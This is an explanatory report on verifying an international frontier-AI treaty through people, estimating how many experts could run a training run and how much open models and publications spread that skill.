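# Is frontier AI expertise concentrated enough to verify a treaty through people?

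## What does verifying an AI treaty through people involve?

Verification lets each party to an arms control agreement check whether the others are keeping to it. Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors confirmed how many warheads were on deployed missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) fixes numbered seals to nuclear material and looks for signs of tampering. An agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence would need something comparable. One option is people-based verification, which checks compliance through the people who build AI systems. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work, and offer them safe ways to report violations, and intelligence services could recruit them as sources. How well this would work depends on how many people in the world can build the most advanced systems and how many a secret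 project would need.

### Why an AI agreement might need checking

The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, gives verification three purposes: detecting violations, deterring parties from attempting them, and building confidence by letting a party show that it complies. For detection, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call for warnings that are "early", before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, and "reliable", so that a violation would very probably trigger one. Deterrence can require less, because a government may hold back from cheating if it merely thinks it would probably be exposed and suffer for it. Confidence is the hardest to build, because an inspector who finds nothing must be able to argue that there was nothing to find.

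The case for verification starts from dangers that cross borders, such as models that make weapons of mass destruction easier to build or systems that escape human control. A country that restrained only its own developers would still face these dangers from everyone else's, and would fall behind as well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not yet had formal peer review, therefore argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI unless they can confirm that others do the same. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. *AI needs trust*, a Lowy Institute commentary of September 2026, argues that AI arms control will fail without a way to check promises, as nuclear disarmament would.

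Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that the United States might manage without an international agreement, at least for a while, if export controls on chips and very strong security around its models preserved its lead. It could then govern frontier AI through domestic law. This option depends heavily on the size of the lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think the lead is small, and that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone.

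Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans, have written a full draft treaty to bring about that halt. The draft forbids both training that uses more than a fixed amount of computation and research that would make training much more efficient. The research ban would be hard to verify without relying on people. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, but a few researchers could work on a new method with ordinary computers, and they might not need a building that satellites could identify.

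Governments are a long way from signing a verifiable AI treaty. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin write that the most concrete result of the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi was an apparent agreement on a channel for reporting AI incidents. They expect binding, verifiable agreements to take much longer.

### What goes into a frontier training run

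A frontier training run is the large computation that produces a model at or near the best capability of its time. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised AI chips, used to train or run models. A run is usually measured in total FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, a standard Nvidia data-centre chip, would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The same chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about twenty years to reach 10²⁵.

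Engineers begin by gathering text, code, images and other data, removing duplicates and junk, and deciding how much of each kind to use. This takes people who can process enormous collections and people with a good sense of which material improves a model.

Pre-training is usually the long computation that outsiders think of as "training a model". The model is a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It learns by predicting the next fragment of each document, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. Researchers first test designs and settings in small experiments, since a bad choice at full scale can waste weeks. Specialists in distributed systems then divide the computation among thousands of chips and keep them synchronized.

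Post-training turns the resulting predictor into something useful. Staff train it further on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to the score for each attempt. This stage needs researchers to design the tasks and scores, testers to measure what the model can do, and often many contractors to write or grade examples.

Meanwhile, technicians and network engineers keep the cluster running. Chips, cables and cooling equipment fail routinely at this scale, so staff replace parts, and the run resumes from the latest saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint.

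Training frontier models takes some tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice or from colleagues and that written instructions do not convey. An engineer who has sat through several large runs may recognise from a wobble in the error curve that a run is about to go wrong, yet be unable to write down a rule for spotting it. If frontier training depends heavily on such skill, only people who have worked beside other practitioners can do it, and inspectors can learn a lot from where those people are. But if papers and code are enough, inspectors would have to watch far more people.

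### The methods

Baker and colleagues use the term "personnel-based verification" for an approach that relies on large groups finding it hard to collude without a disclosure or leak. They count whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as separate layers of checking. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues adds tracking of researchers' employment.

Inspectors interview researchers in the hope that a violator will unintentionally reveal something, for instance through inconsistent accounts. Scher and Thiergart propose holding interviews in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's home government could oversee them to prevent misconduct. This oversight protects the researcher from bullying by the inspector, but it also makes a confession less likely, because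 an official of the suspected state can hear what the researcher says.

Whistleblowers, by contrast, reveal violations on purpose, and a programme that relies on them has to give them a reason to come forward and a safe way to do it. There is ample precedent for rewarding them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report fraud between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting sanctions, and Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which three whistleblowers at Merrill Lynch brought about a $415 million settlement and received $83 million. Protecting them is harder when a state can watch its citizens' phones and computers. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI companies regularly send relevant employees, whether or not they have anything to report, to a nearby building that the inspecting side has secured. Visits would all last the same time, so that nobody could pick out the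 person who talked. Employees could also read the company's own declarations there, on a screen that neither side's representative can see, and say whether they match the work. This would help when someone knows a fact that contradicts a declaration but does not know that a violation has taken place.

Employment tracking means keeping a current record of where people with the relevant skills work. Under the draft treaty, it would cover people who used to work on forbidden topics and people now working in neighbouring fields. Auditors from the United States and China would also work inside selected high-risk organisations. The proposal cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

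National intelligence services can gather evidence without permission from the country under suspicion. Baker and colleagues include intercepting communications and hacking computers in this layer, but only human intelligence, meaning spies, recruited insiders and careless talk, counts as people-based verification in the strict sense. They would leave intelligence gathering to national services, partly because the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. States with weak services would have to rely on those of stronger states, trusting, for example, that the United States has every reason to catch Chinese violations and that China has every reason to catch American ones.

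All four methods look for the human trail, which is the evidence that a project's people leave behind: hires, moves, absences, conversations, leaks and defections. The trail can extend well beyond the researchers. A covert programme is a state-backed AI project that one party conceals from the others. If it needed a hidden data centre, Baker and colleagues would expect the people who knew about it to include construction crews, maintenance and security staff, chip and energy suppliers, people in finance, procurement and legal departments, and the officials who gave the order. Cheating at a site that inspectors already know about would involve fewer of these outsiders. The likely witnesses there are the researchers and engineers on the project, the managers and officials behind it, and whoever had to fool the monitoring equipment.

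Hardware-based methods monitor equipment rather than people, by counting and locating AI chips, inspecting data centres, measuring their power use or building reporting functions into the chips. Chips are a natural thing to count because they are physical, expensive and made by a handful of manufacturers. But many of the more advanced techniques still need years of development, while Scher and Thiergart judge that interviews and whistleblower programmes could be ready in less than a year.

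### The pool and the project team

Verifying an AI treaty through people depends on the size of two groups. The pool is everyone in the world able to lead or usefully staff a frontier training run. A project team is the people a particular project needs, whether its government declares the project or keeps it secret. Tracking experts works best when the pool is small, while leaks are most likely to expose a secret project when its team is large. Scher and colleagues rely on both methods. They think there are few enough top researchers for states to track a significant fraction of them, and they expect a determined intelligence service to notice large secret projects, though perhaps not small ones.

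A larger pool of experts can make a secret project harder to detect, even if the project needs the same share of the pool. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the pool holds 1,000 people, a secret project needs 50 of them, and 100 analysts do the tracking. Each analyst follows ten people, few enough to know their employers, publications and travel. If a tenth of the pool changes jobs or drops out of sight in an ordinary year, the analysts have 100 cases to look into, and another 50 unexplained departures would stand out. Now suppose the pool holds 100,000 people and the project needs 5,000. Each analyst has 1,000 people to follow, and an ordinary year produces 10,000 cases. The project still takes one-twentieth of the pool, but the analysts don't have time to find out where each missing person went.

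A larger team is more likely to leak. If each member independently has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 5 per cent for a team of 50 and more than 99 per cent for a team of 5,000. The general formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the individual chance and *n* is the size of the team.

The same figures determine how much a rival should be reassured by hearing no reports of cheating. A government might initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that the other side is cheating, then hear nothing for a year. Its estimate should fall below 0.2 per cent if cheating would take 5,000 people, but only to about 19 per cent if it would take 50. When cheating takes so few people, confidence is the purpose of verification that suffers most.

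The one-in-1,000 figure is made up, and a state would try to lower the chance by choosing loyal people, watching them closely and telling each of them as little as possible. If it got the individual chance down to one in 100,000, a team of 5,000 would again have about a 5 per cent chance of containing someone who talks. People's decisions to talk are also not independent, since one arrest may frighten a whole team and one scandal may turn many of its members against the state at once. Still, a smaller team is easier to vet and less likely to contain someone who talks, and Wasil and colleagues list keeping the organisation small among the ways to defeat whistleblower schemes.

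Concentrated expertise can therefore make a treaty easier or harder to verify. Inspectors can track experts more easily if few people in the world have the skill, but they are less likely to learn of a project through leaks if it needs only a few of those people. Verification would be hardest with a pool of 100,000 experts and a team of 50, because the 50 would be hard to notice among 10,000 ordinary departures and probably none of them would talk. It would be easiest with a small pool and a large team, because a project that took 500 of the world's 1,000 experts could hardly hide their absence.

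The size of the pool and the number of people a project needs can also change separately. The pool grows as newcomers learn from published research and released models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, though its developer may not publish how it was trained. A fully open model also comes with its data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs, which gives a learner much more to study. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. As it rises, reaching a fixed capability takes less compute, so groups that could never have paid for a large training run can attempt to reach it. AI systems that take over research and engineering work mainly reduce the number of people a project needs, although Baker and colleagues think that some people might remain even then, including the organisation's leaders and the staff who build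 and maintain its data centres.

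## How many people can run a frontier training run?

Published estimates of the AI workforce range from fewer than 150 people to tens of millions, mainly because they count people with different abilities. Most of the figures come from two sources. In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, an August 2025 interview for The Verge, Alex Heath asked David Luan, then head of Amazon's artificial general intelligence research lab, how many people could build a frontier model. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published estimates of several larger groups in the notes to their draft treaty. Each group roughly contains the smaller ones.

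| Group | Estimated size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People fit to direct a frontier run with a very large budget | Under 150 | Luan's judgement |
| Those people plus other highly valuable contributors | About 650, and in any case under 1,000 | Luan's judgement |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 | Scher and colleagues, from lists of contributors to six models |
| Attendees of the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Scher and colleagues, from attendance estimates |
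| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Scher and colleagues, from course enrolments and user accounts |

The sizes of the outer groups are weak evidence of how many people could train a frontier model. For the largest group, Scher and colleagues cite the 4.8 million people who have taken Andrew Ng's machine-learning course and the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Few of them will have trained a large model. Conference attendance is a better sign of professional involvement, but it includes students and specialists from every branch of AI and misses people whose employers don't let them attend. In *AI Sovereignty*, a model of how countries compete for independent AI capability, Clancy and Naugle (2026) treat conference attendance, publications and job advertisements as only rough measures of the workforce,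 partly because many programmers start work without finishing a degree.

### One insider's estimate

Luan told Heath that he had led research and engineering at OpenAI from 2017 to mid-2020, when the company built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT, and had then led the work on large language models at Google. Heath asked him how many people could conceive and build an entire frontier model. Luan said he would trust "probably sub-150" people "with a giant dollar amount of compute". He thought another 500 or so would be extremely valuable on a project that already had enough of those 150. Heath remarked that this still made fewer than 1,000 people, and Luan agreed.

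Luan said the number is small because nobody can divide the work cleanly. In ordinary software, one programmer can write the save feature while another builds the storage behind it. A training project produces a single set of weights, so a decision in pre-training can spoil something in post-training or make the finished model slow to run, often in ways that nobody predicted. Whoever directs the project has to know how the stages affect one another, and Luan thinks people learn this from earlier training attempts. He also expects the best-funded teams to stay small, because each extra person makes decisions that interfere with everyone else's.

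Luan did not say how he had formed this impression. He had worked only for American companies, so he may have known less about who was capable elsewhere. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI name a total of 544 contributors on the models that Scher and colleagues examined. Some of those people must have directed the work, but it is unclear how many of them Luan had in mind.

His test also depends on how much money is at stake. A company that stands to lose a fortune on a failed run will want someone who has already directed a successful one. A government willing to pay for a second attempt could accept someone with less experience, so probably more than 150 people could lead a covert programme.

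High pay is some evidence that proven leaders are scarce. Clancy and Naugle report that the best have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in some cases billions. Luan called such pay rational because so few people have the experience. But he also expected the main remaining research problems to require computing clusters costing tens of billions of dollars. A company spending that much can justify an enormous salary for a slightly better chance of success, even if several hundred other people could have done the job adequately. High pay is therefore better evidence of how much companies value the best people than of how many others could do the job.

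Scher and colleagues write that the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds, but they cite Luan's interview for this, so it is not an independent estimate.

### Counting the names on published models

When AI companies release a new model, they often publish a report naming the people who worked on it. Scher and colleagues added up the names for six models to estimate how many researchers the top companies employ. Baker and colleagues had used similar lists to show that large-scale AI development usually involves hundreds of people who might reveal a violation. They also recorded how many names each company described as "core" contributors.

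| Model (developer) | Names counted by Scher and colleagues | Names counted by Baker and colleagues | Of which core |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | – | 287 | 85 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 470 | – | – |
| Gemini (Google) | 1,135 (Gemini 1.5) | 1,254 | 712 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 559 | 529 | 222 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 199 | – | – |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 177 | – | – |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 168 | – | – |

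Scher and colleagues used six lists containing 2,708 names in total. They raised their estimate to "on the order of 5,000" because Anthropic and xAI, two other leading developers, publish too little for a count, and more companies may also have capable staff. They call this conservative, presumably because a larger pool makes their proposal to track researchers look harder.

Staff totals offer a rough check on the rounding. In August 2025, about 6,500 people on LinkedIn named OpenAI as their employer, 6,500 named Google DeepMind, 3,000 named xAI and 2,000 named Anthropic (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026, *How much technical talent is there?*). The GPT-5 list equals about 7 per cent of OpenAI's total, and the Gemini 1.5 list about 17 per cent of Google DeepMind's. If the share at Anthropic and xAI falls somewhere between, the two companies would add about 360 to 870 people, bringing the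 count to between 3,100 and 3,600. A total of 5,000 would then leave 1,400 to 1,900 people at all other companies in the world combined. The calculation is crude because it combines lists and headcounts from different dates, but it suggests that 5,000 is about right for the middle of 2025.

The figure has probably grown since. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4 in 2023 and 470 for GPT-5 in 2025, an increase of nearly two-thirds, although it may also have begun to credit a wider range of contributors.

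Companies differ on who counts as a contributor. Baker and colleagues counted each distinct name in a report's contributions section and left out external collaborators, but their total for Llama 3 is 30 lower than the other count. The "core" figures differ far more. Google's core group for Gemini is more than eight times the size of OpenAI's for GPT-4, and more than twice OpenAI's entire list. Google may well have needed more people, because Gemini is a family of models that handles images, audio and video as well as text, but a difference this large suggests that the two companies defined "core" differently. Baker and colleagues also warn that the definitions are inconsistent.

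Contributor lists can make the expert group look too large. A list may include both someone who planned the training and someone who spent two weeks preparing a test, because a company loses little by crediting both. Adding lists together also counts researchers twice if they worked on one company's model and then moved to a competitor. Above all, a company may have employed many more people on a model than it needed. Three of the companies in the table credit fewer than 200 people each.

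The same lists leave out many people who would know about a project. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI thanks Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, for designing and managing the infrastructure, and Baker and colleagues infer that Azure's staff are not among the 287 people listed. They think the lists also tend to omit data centre builders and maintenance workers, suppliers' employees and product staff. According to Clancy and Naugle, the people who train frontier models are far outnumbered by those who run the models for customers, look after the data centres and fit AI into other organisations. Scher and colleagues count 896,000 employees at ten hardware companies, but that total includes everyone at Samsung and Huawei, and they suspect that only a few thousand researchers are crucial to AI chips.

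These omissions matter little for tracking experts, because a technician who replaces failed network cables could not design a training run. They matter a great deal for leaks, because that technician could still reveal a violation. A single list can therefore be too long to measure expertise and too short to include everyone who could expose a violation.

### Skill outside the laboratories

Contributor lists also miss capable people who work elsewhere. Schons and colleagues looked for some of them in consulting firms, hoping to find more staff for AI safety research. Between June and August 2025 they screened 2,121 companies and kept 403 that offered machine-learning services. Those firms employed about 3.27 million people in total, and the researchers tried to estimate how many of them could do technical research.

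The main test was whether someone could build and train a model like GPT-2 from start to finish. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and it is tiny by present standards. A qualified person also had to know how to turn a written method into working code, find out why training had gone wrong, and understand research papers. Two human reviewers applied this definition to 585 CVs and accepted 153. The team used their decisions to measure the accuracy of six automatic judges: three keyword searches and three language models that read CVs. The combined method correctly identified 79 per cent of the qualified people and 93 per cent of the unqualified ones.

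Even with that accuracy, a method that wrongly accepts 7.4 per cent of unqualified people would produce about 240,000 false positives among 3.27 million employees. To avoid this, Schons and colleagues started with a prior, an assumption about how common the skill is in firms of each size. They assumed on average that 10 per cent of staff would qualify in firms with fewer than 100 employees, 1 per cent in firms with 1,000 to 10,000, and 0.1 per cent in larger ones. They then used the evidence from each person's CV to raise or lower their estimate of the chance that the person was qualified.

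The estimate depends strongly on the prior, which is the share of staff assumed to be qualified, as a simplified calculation shows. A positive result from the combined method is about 10.7 times as likely for a qualified person as for an unqualified one. If 1 per cent of a firm's staff are qualified, a positive result raises the odds that an employee is qualified from 1 to 99 to 10.7 to 99, a probability of about 10 per cent. Ten flagged employees therefore count as roughly one expert in the estimate. If 30 per cent of staff were qualified, the probability would be about 82 per cent.

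Frontier laboratories have a much higher share of experts than consultancies do, and the method fails badly when applied to them. It finds 9 researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 staff and none at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec with 872 people on LinkedIn. Schons and colleagues call the Anthropic figure implausibly low and blame both the priors and the fact that the language models had not read the CVs of Anthropic's staff. The models did read the CVs of OpenAI's staff, but the final estimate for OpenAI is still only 96. Before the adjustment, the three models had flagged between 397 and 845 OpenAI employees, a range that includes 470, the number of people on the GPT-5 list.

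The priors suit consulting firms better, because the team chose the priors with such firms in mind. The central estimate for these firms is 1,121 people, with an 80 per cent interval from 252 to 3,165. About 400 of these people work in the 20 largest firms, each with at least 10,000 employees, and the method found nobody qualified in 126 of the 403 firms. The total includes 132 people at Yandex, Cohere and Mistral AI, who are not really outsiders because these companies develop their own models.

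A practical test supports the finding that these firms have real skill. Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies, some of them outside the consultancy sample, and gave eight of them a paid three-day trial. Each team had to implement a published method for making a model forget selected knowledge. Three companies scored above 90 per cent, and two more earned a conditional recommendation. But even the highly competent companies preferred to have a senior researcher from outside set the goals and take responsibility for the direction of the research. Luan thinks the 500 valuable contributors he describes also need experienced leaders around them.

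The study matters for treaty verification mainly because it shows that at least several hundred people outside the count of 5,000 company staff have much of the basic knowledge. Someone who has trained a model like GPT-2 understands the whole process on a small scale, but may never have kept thousands of chips working together for weeks. The study also undercounts this group. It covers only consultancies, which leaves out universities, investment firms and most of the software industry. Its searches were in English, and LinkedIn represents some regions poorly. Its instructions to the language models also excluded people who mainly program AI chips or run machine-learning systems unless they also design models, though a frontier project would need many people with those skills.

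### Who could lead, contribute or learn

Suppose again that 100 analysts do the tracking. If they watch only Luan's 150 leaders, each has one or two people to follow and could know them thoroughly. If they watch 5,000 company staff, each has 50, few enough that the analyst can still keep up with their employers and publications. If they watch 70,000 conference attendees, each has 700 and could do little more than check whether a person still had the same job. The right group to watch depends on which people a covert programme could do without.

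A programme that needed an experienced leader would have to recruit from the smallest of these groups. The argument that it would need one rests on Luan's view that the other contributors are valuable only alongside a "critical mass" of the 150. He did not say how many people that would take.

He was much more optimistic about how fast newcomers learn. He told Heath that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier, and that recruits from physics, quantitative finance or undergraduate research can make a large difference very quickly. His lab hired on this basis. On its recruitment page, Amazon asked for "a few dozen" people and welcomed both experts who had trained leading models and candidates from other disciplines, such as physics.

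A newcomer could therefore plausibly become useful within a year, although becoming a leader would usually take longer. Neither Luan nor Scher and colleagues estimate how many people worldwide could become useful that quickly, and the total depends heavily on the share assumed. If one in fifty of the 70,000 conference attendees could, the pool would grow by 1,400 people. If one in ten could, it would grow by 7,000, more than all the technical staff that Scher and colleagues attribute to the top companies. In that case, it would be pointless to track only the people who already work there.

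Newcomers need experienced teachers, however. Luan would surround new recruits with a couple of people who had been through earlier training attempts. If his 650 leaders and contributors each trained two newcomers a year, that would make 1,300, even if many more talented physicists wanted to join. A state with only a handful of experienced people could train far fewer at first. Newcomers also need practice on real training runs, and only organisations with a great deal of compute can offer much of it.

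Current employment probably understates the pool. Luan expects many more people to learn the field's methods, but the number of places on the best-funded projects to stay "somewhat capped" because large teams work badly. Some skilled people will therefore work elsewhere, and a covert programme could recruit them without taking anyone from a well-known company.

### People who have left

The pool also includes people who used to train frontier models, but contributor lists are fixed when a model comes out, so they don't show who has left since. Suppose the top companies keep a steady 5,000 technical staff, and an assumed 10 per cent leave the sector each year and are replaced by newcomers. After five years there would be 2,500 former staff, and trackers would have to follow a total of 7,500 people. Moves between the top companies would not add to this total, but trackers would still have to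 record them.

Luan's career shows how often one experienced person can move. According to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*, he was a director of engineering at OpenAI for several years and a director in Google's research division for just over one, before he helped found Adept, a start-up that built AI agents. He then joined Amazon. *Amazon's AGI lab leader is leaving* (Bonifield, 2026) reported in February 2026 that he was leaving Amazon after less than two years. Luan announced that he would leave that week to "cook up something new", and said he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities.

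His departure was public and presumably innocent, but trackers would have to investigate events like it. One of the few people who had directed large training projects had left a known employer, at a few days' notice, for a project he did not describe. If even a tenth of Luan's 150 did the same each year, trackers would have 15 such cases to explain, which 100 analysts could easily handle. Journalists would help by reporting when leaders move, but they rarely write about engineers two levels down, who might be just as useful to a covert programme.

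Sometimes whole teams move together. Luan brought most of Adept's technical staff with him to Amazon in what Heath calls a "reverse acquihire", where a large company hires a start-up's core team and pays a licensing fee while the rest of the start-up carries on. Heath gives Google's deal with Windsurf and Meta's with Scale AI as later examples. A team that already works well together would be especially valuable to a covert programme, but its departure would be easier to trace than the same number of people resigning separately from different companies.

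Former staff's knowledge can go out of date. Luan told Heath that the recipe for training a leading model has changed several times, and that each change gives newcomers an opening. For instance, developers had to discard much of their text-only work when models began to handle images. He thinks DeepSeek caught up by going straight to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, without repeating every earlier step. Someone who left a leading laboratory in 2022 would have missed the work on reasoning models, but would still know how a large run behaves and could learn some of the newer methods from published research.

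## How much can outsiders learn from published reports, open models and open code?

An engineer who has never worked at a leading laboratory can now download everything needed to train a good small language model, including the data, the code and the logs of an earlier run. The developers of the strongest models publish far less. How much their publications enlarge the pool of people with expertise depends on what they release, because each item saves outsiders a different part of the work.

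### What a developer can publish

Companies that make open-weight models usually release the weights and a technical report. Anyone with enough chips can then run the model, train it further on specialised data, or use its answers to train another model. The weights also reveal the architecture, meaning the number of layers and how they connect. But the weights are only the final result of training, so an outsider can't tell from them which documents the developer used, in what order, or which designs it tried and dropped.

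In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the interviewees discuss an extreme case in which a government steals GPT-4's weights and reads OpenAI's emails for months. Shawn Wang, who runs a small AI company, thought the thieves would still lack experience of managing very large clusters, some of it specific to the data centre Microsoft had built for OpenAI. Alessio Fanelli, an investor, compared the thieves to the Soviet chip industry, saying that a finished product is easier to copy than the process behind it and that the copier soon falls behind again.

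| What the developer releases | What an outsider can do with it | What the outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, adapt it, collect its outputs | The method of training |
| Architecture and hyperparameters | Build a similar network and start from settings that worked once | Evidence that the settings suit other data or a larger model |
| Training data | Skip most of the collecting and filtering, and test changes to the mixture | Data for stages that the developer kept private |
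| Training code | Run the same procedure on similar chips | Practice in fixing it on a larger cluster |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Try a change at a late stage without paying for the earlier ones | The alternatives that the developer rejected |
| Training logs | Compare a new run with a healthy one and notice trouble sooner | Records of runs that the developer abandoned |

Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. In *Olmo 3*, the report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) list theirs. The peak learning rate for the 32-billion-parameter model was twice that for the 7-billion-parameter model. They call this unintuitive, and explain that the larger model's batches were also twice as big, which partly compensates.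 Someone who copied the learning rate but used smaller batches might ruin a training run, so a list of settings is much more useful with the code and logs.

### Fully open models

Ettinger and colleagues released almost everything in the table. Their data includes 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text (a token is a word or part of a word), the 5.9-trillion-token mixture they drew from it for pre-training, and smaller samples for people with few chips. They also published their software for removing duplicates, checkpoints, post-training data and logs.

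They also describe how the work went. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pre-training ran for nine and a half days on half the cluster and then for 35 days on all of it, including the time lost to crashes. At the speed they report, 1,960 tokens per second per chip, 5.5 trillion tokens should take about 32,500 chip-days. Pre-training took about 40,700, so roughly a fifth of the chips' time was lost to crashes, restarts and other slowdowns. The $2.75 million leaves out most of the research, since the team worked out its recipe on smaller models first.

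A common approximation of six FLOP per parameter per token puts Olmo 3's training compute at about 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, speculatively estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵, more than sixty times as much. Olmo 3's documentation therefore covers a training run of a size that the leading companies passed years ago. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵.

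Other groups have published comparable material. Stanford's Marin project wrote detailed retrospectives on its models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers a smaller model trained entirely on AMD's chips, with checkpoints from every major stage, so fully open recipes no longer exist only for Nvidia hardware. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre trained Apertus, whose first version, in September 2025, had up to 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor and includes a retrospective on the pre-training run and a section on engineering problems and their solutions.

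Ettinger and colleagues tested several of these models alongside open-weight ones. The table gives percentage scores on a school mathematics competition (AIME 2025), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

| Model | Parameters | Openness | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think | 32 billion | Fully open | 78.1 | 57.5 | 83.3 |
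| K2-V2 (LLM360) | 70 billion | Fully open | 70.3 | 64.0 | 78.4 |
| Apertus 1.0 | 70 billion | Fully open | 0.1 | 27.9 | 9.7 |
| Olmo 2 | 32 billion | Fully open | 0.9 | 36.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 32 billion | Open-weight | 70.9 | 67.3 | 90.2 |

The best fully open models were close in performance to an open-weight model of similar size that Alibaba had released about seven months earlier, but further from the strongest open-weight models. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, scores 71.5 on GPQA according to Epoch AI, which is 14 points above Olmo 3.1. This gap is approximate because the two scores come from different tests of the same benchmark.

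Apertus 1.0 is some evidence that compute and published methods are not enough to build a strong model. The six-FLOP rule puts the training compute of its largest model at about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times as much as Olmo 3 and close to Epoch AI's estimate for Qwen 3. Yet even before post-training, Apertus scored 39.7 on a group of mathematics tests where Olmo 3 scored 61.9. Much of the gap came from deliberate choices by the Swiss team, which used only permissively licensed data and covered more than 1,000 languages, leaving less room for the mathematics and code that raise such scores. Still, the comparison suggests that the choice of data can matter more than a sixfold difference in compute, and that choosing well takes either experience or someone else's published mixture.

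Later versions improved quickly. Olmo went from 0.9 to 78.1 on the mathematics competition in one generation, after its developers added a long reasoning stage to post-training. Apertus 1.5 added an optional reasoning mode, which raised its smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. Xu and colleagues still say that fully open models trail open-weight ones. The two projects share people as well as documents. Valentina Pyatkin, for example, co-wrote the *Olmo 3* report and is a member of the Apertus 1.5 core team. It is therefore hard to know how much of the Swiss team's progress came from reading and how much came from colleagues who had done similar work.

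### Recipes without data

Most of the strongest downloadable models come with much less documentation than fully open ones. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 releases on 24 yes-or-no questions about pre-training, such as whether the developer published the training code or said how much compute the final run used. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.2 out of 24, and the 14 fully open ones averaged 16.1. None of the open-weight developers published their pre-training code or enough information for someone else to recreate their data. They usually gave the size of their data, but adequately explained how they acquired it for only five of the 27 releases.

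Disclosure has also tended to shrink. Islam and Zaman compared each release with the one before it in the same family and found that the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. DeepSeek's first three entries each scored 6, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. Meta's report on the first Llama named its data sources and the share of each, but its later reports did not.

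These scores probably understate what a specialist can learn. A developer got no credit for incomplete information, so a report that gave chip-hours but did not separate pre-training from other uses could score zero on compute. The questions also concentrate on data and compute, while much of the value of DeepSeek's papers lies in methods that other developers can adopt. The scores are also partly a matter of judgement. ChatGPT proposed them and both researchers checked them, but the researchers did not score the releases independently.

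One such method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), DeepSeek's algorithm for reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely in future. Suppose right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, before rescaling. A good programmer could probably write this from the paper in a few days. It is much harder to collect enough problems that a program can score reliably and that suit the model's ability. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

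Epoch AI's estimates of compute and capability suggest how much these less visible parts matter. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The last column of the table gives a stronger closed model that was already available when each open-weight model came out.

| Open-weight model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Closed model already out (ECI) |
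|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 | o1 (143) |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 141 | Grok 4 (147) |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 | Grok 4 (147) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | Gemini 3 Pro (153) |
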